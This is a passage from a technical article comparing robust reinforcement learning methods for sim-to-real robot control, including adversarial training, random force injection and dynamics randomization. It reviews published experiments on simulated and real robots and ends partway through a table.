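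Pinto and colleagues also mention giving the adversary "super-powers", such as suddenly changing the friction or a mass. The adversaries in their experiments could only apply forces.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method, starting from different random seeds. Without any disturbance, RARL had the higher average return on every task except the pendulum, where the two methods were equal. The best single policies were much closer:

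| Task | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy gains 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, and loses about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. Some of its advantage in the averages therefore comes from fewer failed training runs rather than from better tolerance of simulator errors.

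To test the policies under attack, the researchers froze each one and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies kept higher returns than the others, which the researchers attribute to training against similar adversaries. The test favored RARL because the new adversaries applied the same kind of force to the same body parts as those used in RARL training.

The tests with changed mass and friction are more informative, because neither method had trained on such changes. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum, or of the torso in the other tasks, and separately the friction of the three robots that run or hop. In their graphs, RARL's returns held up better across the tested masses, and the baseline's returns fell sharply when friction differed from its training value. When both mass and friction changed, RARL did better for most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

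The behavior of the hopper's adversary suggests why training against forces also helped the policy handle changes in friction. The adversary pushed against the direction of travel while the foot was in the air and upward while the foot was on the ground. The upward push reduces friction. For example, if the foot presses on the floor with 35 newtons and the friction coefficient is 1, the floor can resist a sideways push of up to 35 newtons. An upward force of 5 newtons lowers this limit to 30, as if the coefficient had dropped to 0.86. The adversary would need 17.5 newtons to imitate a coefficient of 0.5.

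### When a modeling error is equivalent to a force

The simulator equation from the start shows how far the idea goes. Let $M'$, $b'$ and $f'$ be the real robot's inertia, its gravity and rotation terms, and its contact forces, and let $M$, $b$ and $f$ be the simulated ones. If the points of contact are the same, the simulated robot accelerates exactly like the real one once it also feels the force

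$$d = (M-M')\,\ddot q + (b-b') + J^\top(f'-f)$$

Some $d$ therefore exists for any error in mass, friction or contact, including a simulator artifact. If the simulated floor holds back a sunken foot with 20 newtons that a real floor would not supply, an opposing force of 20 newtons cancels the artifact. An exact solution of the game guarantees the protagonist a return of at least the game's value against any allowed adversary. So if $d$ is always an allowed force, the policy has a guaranteed minimum return on the real robot, even when no simulator in a randomized family resembles that robot.

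$d$ must act in the right place and with the right strength at every step. The hopper moves in a plane and has six coordinates: three joint angles, plus the height, horizontal position and tilt of its torso. A complete correction therefore needs six numbers, but the adversary chooses only two. The adversary's force is also limited. If the real torso were 20% heavier than the simulated one, the missing weight alone would be 6.9 newtons. That exceeds the 5-newton limit in Chen and colleagues' version, and the weight acts on the torso, while the adversary pushes on the foot.

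Other simulator errors are harder to model as forces. A late command is equivalent to a force at the motors, but this force can be as large as the motors' full strength. A wrong sensor reading changes what the policy observes without changing the physics, so it isn't a force. In the puck experiment, leaving sensor noise out of training caused the largest drop in performance on the real arm.

### Could an adversary make a shared artifact unprofitable?

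Suppose the invented robot's feet sink into the floor in every simulator, so that the exploit returns 130 and the honest gait 100. Randomizing friction and mass can't change the order. An adversary can, if it hurts the exploit enough. If its forces cost the exploit $c_e$ points and the honest gait $c_h$, the honest gait wins when

$$c_e - c_h > 30$$

For example, the adversary might pull each foot upward just as it starts to grip. If this lowers the exploit's return from 130 to 80, and lowers the return of a gait that doesn't use the exploit from 100 to 90, training will favor the second gait. This is the best argument for expecting RARL to do something that randomization can't.

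But the adversary may lower the return from a normal gait more than the return from an exploit. For example, a robot whose feet sink into the simulated floor is harder to push sideways. If the most damaging pushes lower the exploit's return from 130 to 120 and the normal gait's from 100 to 65, the exploit's advantage grows from 30 points to 55. Adversarial training would then strengthen the policy's reliance on the exploit.

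Each team of hide-and-seek agents was in effect the other's adversary. The seekers discovered box surfing while trying to beat the hiders, who eventually made it ineffective. An adversary can also win through artifacts because it acts in the same flawed engine as the protagonist. For example, a force adversary might press a foot so deep into a soft floor that the solver throws the robot into the air. The protagonist would then train to defend against something that can't happen in reality.

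Pinto and colleagues did not investigate either possibility. They trained and tested every policy in MuJoCo under the same contact rules, so their results show robustness to mass, friction and pushes, and they don't tell us whether the policies relied on artifacts. (Other teams have since tried adversarial training on real robots.)

### Adversaries that choose the parameters

Some methods give the adversary control of the simulator's settings instead. *EPOpt* has a similar effect without a learned adversary. In Active Domain Randomization, a group of learned policies picks the parameters to train on. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) describe this method as close to their own in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*.

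An adversary that chooses simulation parameters can select only from the randomized family, so like any worst-case training, it can't discourage reliance on an artifact that every member shares. An adversary that applies forces isn't confined to the family, but the motion it causes may not match any real robot's.

### Opponents that are too strong

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, identify two practical problems with RARL. Training can be unstable because each policy faces an opponent that keeps changing, and the adversary may make the task impossible. In one experiment, the protagonist drives a car that must merge onto a highway, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. After about 20 rounds of zero-sum training, the adversary had learned to block the lane, and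 the protagonist only ever learned to drive into the end of the ramp.

Their remedy for impossible tasks changes what the adversary maximizes:

$$\alpha\,(-R) + (1-\alpha)\,V^*$$

Here $R$ is the protagonist's expected return and $V^*$ is the highest return that any policy could get against the same adversary. The researchers estimate $V^*$ by training a third policy. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the zero-sum game. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the adversary maximizes the protagonist's *regret*, $V^* - R$, so the adversary gains nothing by blocking the road completely.

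For the instability, they treat training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The protagonist leads. If $\theta$ stands for its parameters, $\psi$ for the adversary's parameters and $r^*(\theta)$ for the adversary's best response, the protagonist updates along

$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta} + \frac{dr^*(\theta)}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}$$

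where $f$ is the protagonist's expected return. Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second accounts for how the adversary will react to the change. It requires second derivatives, whose cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is expensive for large networks.

Huang and colleagues also tested this on a simulated lunar lander. The adversary chose the delay before each command took effect, from 0 to 10 steps. Policies trained with $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.5 coped best with fixed delays. Those trained at 0.6 and 1 were too cautious, and those trained at 0 were not robust. The Stackelberg update made training steadier than two standard update schemes with the same $\alpha$. Every method had low returns at delays above four steps.

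*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses a threshold on return to exclude impossible settings. Its method, FARR, defines a setting as *feasible* if some policy can reach a return of at least $\lambda$ in it, and gives the adversary a large penalty for proposing any other setting. In one example, a robot must decide whether to look for a bowl in one of three cabinets. One is locked, and another is open but hard to reach. A zero-sum adversary always puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to look. With the penalty, the adversary chooses the hard-to-reach cabinet, and the robot learns to look every time.

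The researchers then tried FARR on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. At every step, the simulator applied a horizontal push to the torso, drawn from a probability distribution whose shape the adversary chose. Some distributions made progress practically impossible, and the plain zero-sum method kept selecting these and failed to learn. FARR generally had the best worst-case return over the feasible distributions, although randomization and a regret-based method matched it in a few cases. FARR's adversary tried random settings and kept a weighted mixture of the most damaging ones, rather than learning to find them. This random search would work less well with dozens of parameters.

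Both remedies depend on the returns achievable in the simulator, including those from exploits. Suppose the invented robot uses the honest gait, and its feet sink in some simulators but not in others. The best possible return is 130 in the simulators where they sink, so the regret there is 30, compared with zero in the rest. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore choose the simulators in which the exploit works, and the protagonist will learn to use it. FARR has the same weakness if $\lambda$ is too high. At $\lambda = 110$, every simulator without the artifact counts as infeasible, because no policy can reach 110 there, and the adversary is penalized for proposing it. Setting $\lambda$ at 100 or below keeps those simulators available. The threshold should therefore be based on an estimate of the return the real robot can achieve, not on the best simulated return.

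### Training against several adversaries

A protagonist can also overfit to its opponent. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. They therefore train several adversaries and pick one at random for each episode. If the robot leans too far against one, another can exploit this by pushing from the other side.

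Their adversaries add to the robot's motor commands instead of pushing on its body. The robot's own commands range from −1 to 1, and an adversary can change each by up to 0.25. To test for overfitting, the researchers paired each trained protagonist with adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained against one adversary did well against it and badly against the others, while those trained against three did well against nearly all.

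They then changed the physics. In the first test for each robot, they scaled the torso's mass and the friction of all the robot's parts. The randomized policies had trained on exactly these ranges. In the second test, they gave only some parts extreme friction. Each number is an average return over ten seeds.

| Robot and test | No adversary | Randomized mass and friction | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
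|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first | 1182 | 2662 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 |
| Hopper, second | 472 | 1636 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| HalfCheetah, first | 5659 | 3864 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 |
| HalfCheetah, second | 5592 | 3656 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant (four legs), first | 6336 | 6743 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 |
| Ant (four legs), second | 2908 | 3613 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

In the first test, a single adversary made almost no difference, and on Hopper it slightly lowered the return. This conflicts with Pinto and colleagues' results. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL worked better because its designers chose by hand where the forces would act. If so, RARL depends on the engineer knowing the robot's weak points, much as dynamics randomization depends on knowing which parameters to randomize.

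Training with three or five adversaries helped clearly on Hopper and modestly elsewhere. Randomization did even better on Hopper and Ant, but it lowered HalfCheetah's return by about a third. The HalfCheetah policy had specialized in low friction and did worse on the rest of its training range, which is possible when training optimizes average return. When the researchers changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the normal value, randomization became the most robust method.

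An adversary that adds to motor commands is more limited in the simulator artifacts it can counteract than one that pushes on the body. The hopper has three motors but six coordinates, so even several such adversaries can't directly cancel a false contact force on the foot. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their adversaries can represent only a restricted class of physical changes and suggest letting future ones alter the dynamics directly.

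### Learned models that predict bad outcomes

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, come closer to this. Their method first trains a network $p$ to predict the next state and reward from data collected in the simulator. A second network $g$ takes this prediction and makes it worse for the policy, which then trains on the altered predictions. Training $g$ minimizes

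$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,p) + \eta\,\ln g(s',r)\,\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)\Big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V(s')$ is the return expected from there. The first term measures how far the altered predictions are from the original ones and keeps them close. The second makes outcomes with a high return less likely. A larger $\eta$ gives a more pessimistic model.

On Hopper, the altered model made the torso rotate faster and slowed both the leg joints and the robot's forward motion, all of which make hopping harder. The researchers trained policies on three tasks, with only three seeds per method, and then tested them with changed masses and friction. The pessimistic model usually gave better results than the same algorithm without it. Its robustness often fell between that of ordinary training and RARL, which the researchers expected because RARL can interfere with the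 simulator itself.

This kind of adversary can change every part of the next state, so in principle it could predict that a foot slips where the simulator lets it grip. That would remove the benefit of a shared artifact without anyone having to identify it. But $g$ has no information about real floors. It makes the small changes that most reduce the policy's return, and the first term penalizes changes as large as turning a firm grip into a slip.

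### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Most of these methods are hard to compare because their designers first tested them on tasks and disturbances of their own choosing. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a common benchmark with more than sixty tasks. It can disturb a policy's observations, its commands or the environment, either at random or through an adversary, which can be a language model. They found that current algorithms often fell short on challenging tasks even when the benchmark disturbed only one of the three.

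In October 2026, Chen and colleagues released a library that tests 17 robust methods, including RARL and dynamics randomization, alongside six standard ones. The main comparison covers 220 changes to the test conditions and uses a scale on which 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert. Both groups scored lower under stronger changes, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the strongest. RARL and randomization, which the library groups together because both disturb the simulated environment, scored an average of 6.6 points higher than the same algorithms without them.

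A separate comparison on Hopper included weaker motors, noise in the motion, and pushes of 60 newtons on the torso, twelve times RARL's limit in training. A randomized policy did best against delays and changes in the dynamics. This doesn't settle whether randomization is better than a force adversary, because the two used different learning algorithms. The randomized policy used soft actor-critic, and algorithms of that type generally scored higher on the walking and hopping tasks, whether or not they were robust.

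Combinations of changes remain difficult for robust methods. When friction, masses, motor strength, pushes, motor noise and delay all changed together on Hopper, the two strongest robust methods lost more than half of their normal scores. Policies with the same high success rate can also behave differently. In a drawer-opening task with a robot arm, a randomized policy and one trained with SPiDR, which adds a safety penalty to randomization, both succeeded in 99.6% of trials. The SPiDR policy stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while the randomized policy never did.

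The changes in the main comparison affect gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction, wind and motor commands, but not the contact rules, contact softness or physics time step. A policy could therefore score well on all 220 by using an exploit that still works when friction and gravity change.

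## Random forces, adversaries and parameter ranges compared on real robots

Pinto and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation. A few other groups have trained policies for one task with competing methods and run them all on the same robot.

### Random forces on a robot arm

*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared methods on a Sawyer, a seven-jointed robot arm, using policies trained in MuJoCo. For reaching, the end of the arm had to stop within 1 centimeter of a point above a table. For pushing, the arm had to move a box-shaped puck to within 3 centimeters of a goal. For sliding, it had to tilt a cardboard plate so that an object slid to within 2.3 centimeters of a goal without falling off.

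The researchers first adjusted the simulated arm until it responded to commands much like the real one. Starting from these values, they trained policies in four ways:

- **No randomization.** Every episode used the same simulator.
- **Randomized parameters.** Masses, friction, controller gains, delays and noise varied, for a total of 31 to 67 parameters depending on the task.
- **Random force injection.** The parameters stayed fixed, and the simulator added a random force to every joint and movable object at each time step.
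- **Random forces with sensor noise.** This added noisy and delayed observations.

Random force injection adds one term, $f_r$, to the simulator equation from earlier:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + b(q,\dot q) = u + J^\top f + f_r$$

Each component of $f_r$ is drawn from a uniform distribution centered on zero, so the researchers had to set only 7 to 13 ranges, which took a few hours. Setting the ranges for the dynamics parameters took several days, and the researchers readjusted them after seeing how the policies did on the real arm.

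These are the success rates of the policies without memory:

| Training | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real | Sliding, simulated | Sliding, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100% | 19% | 100% | 19% | 100% | 0% |
| Randomized parameters | 99% | 62% | 55% | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| Random forces | 100% | 86% | 100% | 81% | 78% | 14% |
| Random forces and sensor noise | 99% | 71% | 64% | 38% | 56% | 0% |

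Each real-robot percentage comes from 21 trials for reaching and pushing but only 7 for sliding, so the 14% is a single success. Random forces clearly did better than randomized parameters at pushing (17 successes against 7), but their lead at reaching (18 against 13) could be chance. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse.

Part of the difference in pushing arose before transfer. The policy with randomized parameters succeeded in only 55% of trials in its training simulations, so it had not learned the task well. In the sliding task on the real arm, the policy with randomized parameters never dropped the object but also failed to reach the goal in every trial. The policy trained with random forces was less conservative and dropped the object in 57% of trials.

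Valassakis and colleagues also tested three types of policy that adapt to the dynamics as they run. One had an LSTM memory, like OpenAI's policies. Another predicted the simulator's parameters from recent motion, and a third made ten steps of probing movements before starting the task. None did better than the memoryless policy trained with random forces. The policy that predicted parameters behaved so dangerously in the pushing task that the researchers did not run the full trials.

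This conflicts with OpenAI's results, in which memory helped. The researchers suggest that episodes of 6 to 8 seconds may be too short for a policy to identify the dynamics, or that their networks needed more tuning. Short episodes don't explain the reaching results, because the LSTM policies succeeded in at least 99% of simulated trials of the same length but in at most 29% of real ones, regardless of how they were trained. A policy with memory observes how the arm responds over time, so it can depend on more regularities of the simulated motion. It may have come to rely on details that the real arm lacks, but the researchers did not test this.

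### What wide randomization costs

*Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler task to measure how randomization affects learning and transfer. A KUKA arm moved two of its joints to bring its end to a target and hold it there. The return was minus the sum of the distances to the target, so values closer to zero are better.

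The researchers randomized the observation delay (up to 1 second), the stiffness and damping with which the joints approached the commanded speed, and noise (up to 10%). They deliberately made the ranges unrealistic, widening each one until a policy trained without randomization lost more than 10% of its performance.

One of the four strategies, full randomization, varied all three parameters from the start. The other three began with a policy trained without randomization and then varied one parameter at a time, added the parameters cumulatively, or varied all three at once. For each strategy, the researchers took the policy that did best in simulation and ran it on the real arm with 50 targets. They then repeated the experiment for some strategies, lowering the joint speed in training to match the speed used in the tests.

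| Strategy | Simulated return | Real return | Real return, slower training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | −72.0 | −142.5 | −129.1 |
| One parameter at a time | −74.6 to −80.4 | −113.0 to −132.7 | −115.2 to −135.2 |
| Cumulative | −77.0 to −81.8 | −118.9 to −171.8 | not tested |
| All at once, after training without | −76.5 | −167.5 | not tested |
| Full randomization from the start | −96.0 | −109.1 | −197.2 |
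| Formula for the joint angles, no learning | −66.6 | −77.5 | not applicable |

The ranges in the table cover all six orders of the three parameters. In the first experiment, full randomization gave the worst policy in simulation but the best learned policy on the real arm. That policy lost 13 points in transfer, compared with 70 for the policy trained without randomization. With slower joints and the same ranges, full randomization did much worse in simulation too, and its policy did worse than the unrandomized one on the real arm. The researchers think the slower movement made exploration harder under such strong randomization. They also say they have not established whether the differences are statistically significant.

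In the unrandomized simulator, observations arrived without delay and joints reached the commanded speed instantly. These artifacts let a policy correct small errors by reversing abruptly, without penalty. On the real arm, the fully randomized policy settled near most targets, while the researchers saw the other policies jitter around them. Policies that rely on instant response would be expected to jitter, but a policy with too little practice with delays would also overshoot and correct itself.

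*Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) tries to reduce the performance loss caused by robust training. On a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, its policy stayed closer to a commanded walking speed of 1 meter per second than the baseline did in all five test scenarios.

### An adversary computed from the value function

Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, brought worst-case training to real machines without training a second network as the adversary. Their method, *robust fitted value iteration*, learns a value function $V(x)$, the return that the policy can expect from state $x$. It also needs the machine's equations of motion in the form

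$$\dot x = a(x;\theta) + B(x;\theta)\,u$$

where $u$ is the motor command, $\theta$ the physical parameters, $a$ the motion without any command, and $B$ the effect of the command. The policy picks commands that move the state toward higher values of $V$, after allowing for the cost of the command. The adversary pushes toward lower values, in four ways:

- The state adversary adds a disturbance to $\dot x$, to represent physics missing from the simulator.
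- The action adversary adds one to $u$, to represent imperfect motors.
- The observation adversary shifts the state used in the equations, to represent sensor errors.
- The model adversary changes the parameters $\theta$ by up to 15%.

For a limit $\alpha$ on its size, the worst state disturbance points straight down the slope of the value function:

$$\xi_x = -\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x V}{\lVert\nabla_x V\rVert}$$

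RARL's adversary could push only on chosen parts of the body, but this one can disturb every coordinate, so it could cancel any simulator error within its size limit.

The researchers tested the method on two machines that must swing a pendulum up and balance it. One was a cart-pole. The other was a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from the end of a horizontal arm that a motor turns. They compared it with the same method without adversaries and with standard algorithms, including soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), with and without randomized parameters. These are results on the unmodified machines:

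| Training | Cart-pole success | Cart-pole return | Furuta success | Furuta return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, four adversaries | 100% | −74 | 100% | −278 |
| Value iteration, no adversary | 73% | −144 | 100% | −82 |
| SAC | 53% | −145 | 100% | −351 |
| SAC, randomized parameters | 40% | −296 | 100% | −92 |
| PPO | 0% | −184 | 60% | −755 |
| PPO, randomized parameters | 40% | −144 | 100% | −81 |

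Randomizing parameters clearly helped on the Furuta pendulum but gave mixed results on the cart-pole. According to Lutter and colleagues, small parameter errors matter a lot on the pendulum because it weighs only 24 grams, and training varied those parameters. They say the main errors on the cart-pole were gear slack and the extra force needed to get the cart moving, neither of which training varied.

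The researchers then attached small weights to the pendulums. The adversarially trained policy moved almost exactly as before, though it failed slightly more often on the cart-pole. The other policies often needed more preliminary swings, and some moved erratically on the Furuta pendulum.

The adversarially trained policy achieved this by applying full power as soon as the pendulum left its intended path. On the cart-pole, this overcame the friction that held the cart in place. On the Furuta pendulum, it made the machine chatter while balancing, because small delays in the real control loop made each strong correction slightly late. The policy incurred about 90% of its control penalty while balancing, which explains its poor return of −278 despite perfect success.

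The simulator's lack of delay is an artifact, and forceful feedback works best when the response is instant. Training against the four adversaries therefore seems to have made the policy rely more on an artifact that none of them was designed to represent. Lutter and colleagues note more generally that this kind of robustness can make a policy more sensitive to errors left out of the specification. The harm was mild here, since the policy still balanced the pendulum in every trial.

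A strong adversary can also prevent learning. A version of the method that learned only from states its own policy visited failed on the simulated cart-pole when the adversaries exceeded 30% of their full strength, and on the Furuta pendulum when they exceeded 10%. The adversaries kept the pendulum from reaching the top, so the policy never discovered the reward there.

### An adversary on a robot without a simulator

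In *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024), the strength of the adversary adjusts itself. The robot learns a model $p$ that predicts the next state $s'$ and reward $r$, and the adversary learns disturbances $d$ that make prediction difficult. Training aims to satisfy the condition

$$-\ln p(s',r\mid s,a) \;\le\; -\ln p(s',r\mid s,a,d) + \rho$$

The left side is the prediction error of a model that doesn't know the disturbance, and the right side is the error of a model that does, plus a tolerance $\rho$. Training weakens the adversary if the disturbances push the difference between the two errors above $\rho$, and lets it become stronger if the difference is small.

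Kobayashi trained a four-legged robot this way entirely on hardware, with about 80 minutes of recorded experience. The adversary applied virtual horizontal forces, and the robot's control software responded as if they were real pushes. After 40 minutes of training, mostly with weak disturbances, the robot tried to stand still under a force of about 150 newtons (roughly its own weight) and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, it walked in the direction of the force instead. It also followed the pull when a person tugged it in each of four directions. With training extended to 120 minutes, the adversary became too aggressive and the robot failed more often.

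The robot experiment used no simulator, so the policy had no simulator artifacts to exploit. The improvement was ordinary robustness to disturbances. The same robustness could explain why a policy trained against an adversary in simulation does well on hardware, so that success by itself isn't evidence that the adversary stopped the policy from exploiting simulator artifacts.

### Random torques on a humanoid

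Random forces have also worked for walking. In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) report that random forces can emulate dynamics randomization when training legged robots. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) compared an extended version of the random-force method with randomized parameters and a third approach on TOCABI, a humanoid weighing about 100 kilograms.

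They treat model errors as equivalent to forces, and point out that the simulator's equations limit which torques randomized parameters can imitate. For example, randomization can't produce the torque of a flexing joint if the simulator doesn't model flexible joints. The third approach instead generates torques with a small neural network whose weights are random and change every episode. The network receives the robot's state, so a given motion always produces the same disturbance within an episode. Unlike an adversary, the network doesn't learn. OpenAI had used networks with random weights in a similar role for the Rubik's cube.

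The researchers trained all the policies in Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo and on the robot:

| Test | Randomized parameters | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo with springs in the joints, average speed (target 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| MuJoCo with soft, rough ground and altered feet, policies still walking after 60 seconds | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
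| Real robot on a thick gym mat | All policies fell | Some succeeded | All succeeded |

All three methods transferred about equally well on the ordinary laboratory floor, so the advantage appeared only on unusual ground. Tests in the training engine gave a misleading ranking. In that engine, with the parameter ranges used in training, policies trained with randomized parameters succeeded in 94% of episodes and those trained with random forces in 82%, but the policies trained with random forces did better on the mat.

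Two other recent papers also tested how well legged robots resist pushes. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot trained with an adversary stayed up about 15% longer on average under constant forces. *ADAPT* (2026) gives a humanoid's policy an estimate of the disturbance at each joint instead of training it against an adversary. On the real robot, this policy resisted external forces better than the baseline, and the researchers also tested it with weights of 1 to 4 kilograms on one hand.

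### Why unspecific forces might work

If random forces help, it is probably not because they make the simulator resemble the real robot. When a real joint has more friction than the simulated one, the extra friction opposes a movement throughout, while random forces largely cancel out. If a simulator draws a new force between −10 and 10 newtons every 2 milliseconds, the average force over a tenth of a second is typically only about 0.8 newtons. Randomized parameters can reproduce the extra friction exactly, yet policies trained with them transferred no better to the Sawyer arm than policies trained with random forces.

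Random forces also leave the simulator's artifacts in place. Friction, time step and contact rules don't change between episodes, so every episode has the same artifacts.

One explanation is that both methods lower the average return from finely tuned behavior, whatever it is tuned to, so the engineer doesn't need to know that an exploit exists. Suppose the invented robot's exploit works only if a foot lands within 1 millimeter of a particular spot, and that one landing decides the whole episode. With the same returns as before, the exploit must work more than two thirds of the time to beat the ordinary gait. If random forces scatter the landings in a bell curve centered on the spot, the exploit does worse than the ordinary gait once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.03 millimeters.

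If this is right, random forces should do little against exploits that tolerate imprecision, such as one that works anywhere within a centimeter of a given spot, or feet gripping wherever they sink in. A hide-and-seek agent could probably keep surfing on its box while small forces jostled it. Random forces would also discourage precise behavior that works in reality, such as fitting a peg into a tight hole.

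Ordinary robustness explains the hardware results just as well. A policy trained to recover from random pushes can also handle unexpected friction as another disturbance, whether or not it would otherwise have learned to exploit the simulator. Some policies may never learn a harmful exploit, since the four-legged robot in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) walked without dynamics randomization.

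### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A researcher could plant an artifact in the simulator, such as a strip of floor with impossibly good grip, and vary its width. If random forces work by making finely tuned behavior earn too little reward to be worth using, policies should stop using narrow strips as the forces increase but continue to use wide ones. A policy that had only become better at recovering from pushes might keep using the narrow strips too.

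For artifacts already in the simulator, researchers could run the earlier overlap and replay checks on policies trained with and without random forces, and log how much energy contacts add to the motion. A robust policy may pass the replay check just because it tolerates most changes, so researchers would need to compare the replay with an ordinary push that disturbs the motion about equally. If training with random forces improves recovery from the push but doesn't change the overlap or the added energy, it has made the policy more robust without removing the exploit.

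None of the hardware comparisons measured reliance on simulator artifacts. Valassakis and colleagues recorded successes and falls, and Lutter and colleagues recorded returns. Cha and colleagues came closest when they changed the softness of MuJoCo's contacts, but they also made the ground rougher and altered the robot's feet in the same test. Soft ground is harder to walk on even for a policy that uses no artifacts.

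## Quadrupeds that walked without randomization

To measure how much randomization contributes to transfer, researchers have to train the same robot without it. They have done this with several legged robots, and some of the policies still produced walking on hardware.

### The Minitaur's motors and delays

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained policies for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg. They first used the Bullet physics engine with its default motors. The policy learned to walk slowly in simulation, but the real robot fell immediately.

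Two simulator artifacts turned out to be major causes. Bullet moves a motor toward a target angle $q^{*}$ and target speed $v^{*}$ by finding a torque that satisfies

$$k_p\,(q^{+} - q^{*}) = k_d\,(v^{*} - \dot q^{+})$$

where $q^{+}$ and $\dot q^{+}$ are the angle and speed at the *end* of the time step, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ set how strongly the motor corrects errors. A real motor controller knows only the current angle and speed. The simulated motor in effect responds to a position it has not reached yet, so it can stay steady with settings that make a real motor oscillate. Bullet also carries out commands and reports sensor readings instantly, which hides the same kind of instability.

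Tan and colleagues replaced the default motor model with one that computes voltage from the motor's present angle, current from voltage, and torque from current. A real motor's torque levels off at high currents, so they included that effect. They measured the delay by sending a motor a brief pulse and timing how long the report of its movement took to arrive. The delay was about 3 milliseconds for the motor controller and 15 to 19 for the computer that runs the policy. They also took a Minitaur apart and weighed the pieces.

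The team then randomly varied mass and motor strength by up to 20% either way, inertia by up to 50%, delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds, and foot friction from 0.5 to 1.25. They also randomized battery voltage, motor friction, control timing and sensor errors. They based most ranges on measured values plus a small margin, to avoid overcautious gaits, and left Bullet's other contact settings at their defaults. Every 1.2 seconds, the simulator also pushed the robot in a random direction with 130 to 220 newtons for 0.06 seconds.

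The team trained 100 trotting controllers per setup to see what each change added, then ran the three with the highest simulated returns on the robot, three times each. This test is demanding because a controller that exploits a simulator artifact well would tend to rank near the top.

Controllers trained in the default simulator did well in simulation and badly on the robot, with or without random pushes in training. When training included pushes, the new motor model and the simulated delay, controllers earned similar returns in simulation and on the robot. Without either the motor model or the delay, they did not work on the robot. Random forces had been enough for the Sawyer arm, but the researchers had calibrated the simulated arm first.

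Randomization narrowed the remaining gap. Tan and colleagues report random parameters and random pushes together because the two had similar effects. The best group combined randomization with only four observations: the body's roll and pitch and how fast each was changing. In all nine of its runs, the robot trotted more than 3 meters and stayed upright for the full six seconds or so. Adding the eight motor angles to the observations raised the return in simulation but lowered it on the real robot. Tan and colleagues think that the more readings a policy uses, the less likely the real robot's readings are to resemble those from training. Extra readings also give a policy more details of the simulator to rely on.

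The random pushes could not have corrected the simulator's instant response, because that artifact was present in every simulated run. Delay could be randomized only after it was added to the simulator.

### A Laikago trained in one simulator

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* used the Laikago, a larger quadruped with twelve motorized joints. It reports that policies for walking, trotting and pacing (moving both legs on one side together) transferred directly to the robot without dynamics randomization. An earlier project had trained the Laikago on similar gaits with randomization, but direct transfer failed and the policies needed further adaptation on the robot.

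The policy corrects a rough sketch of the gait. Its output is a target angle $j_d$ for each joint, which a simple controller turns into torque:

$$\tau = k_p(j_d - j) - k_d\,\dot j$$

Here $j$ is the actual joint angle. The researchers set $k_p$ to 40, so a joint 0.1 radians from its target receives 4 newton-meters of torque. The earlier project used a much stiffer setting of 220. Its policy also received raw sensor readings, whereas the new policies received an estimate of the body's velocity.

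Before running the policies on the robot, the researchers tested them in simulation with extra mass, weaker joint control, delays, slopes and a five-second sideways push. A policy passed if it stayed up for more than 10 seconds. The policies already tolerated larger errors than related projects usually randomize over. Those projects typically vary mass by 20%, for example, although the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is usually within 5% of the true value.

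To explain the earlier failure, the team brought back its design choices one at a time. They trained pacing policies without the velocity estimate and trotting policies with $k_p=160$ (220 could make the robot unstable), each with and without randomizing mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay. The numbers below are averages over three policies in simulation, and the last column gives the result on the robot.

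| Policy | Extra mass | Longest delay | Strongest sideways push | Steepest climb | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
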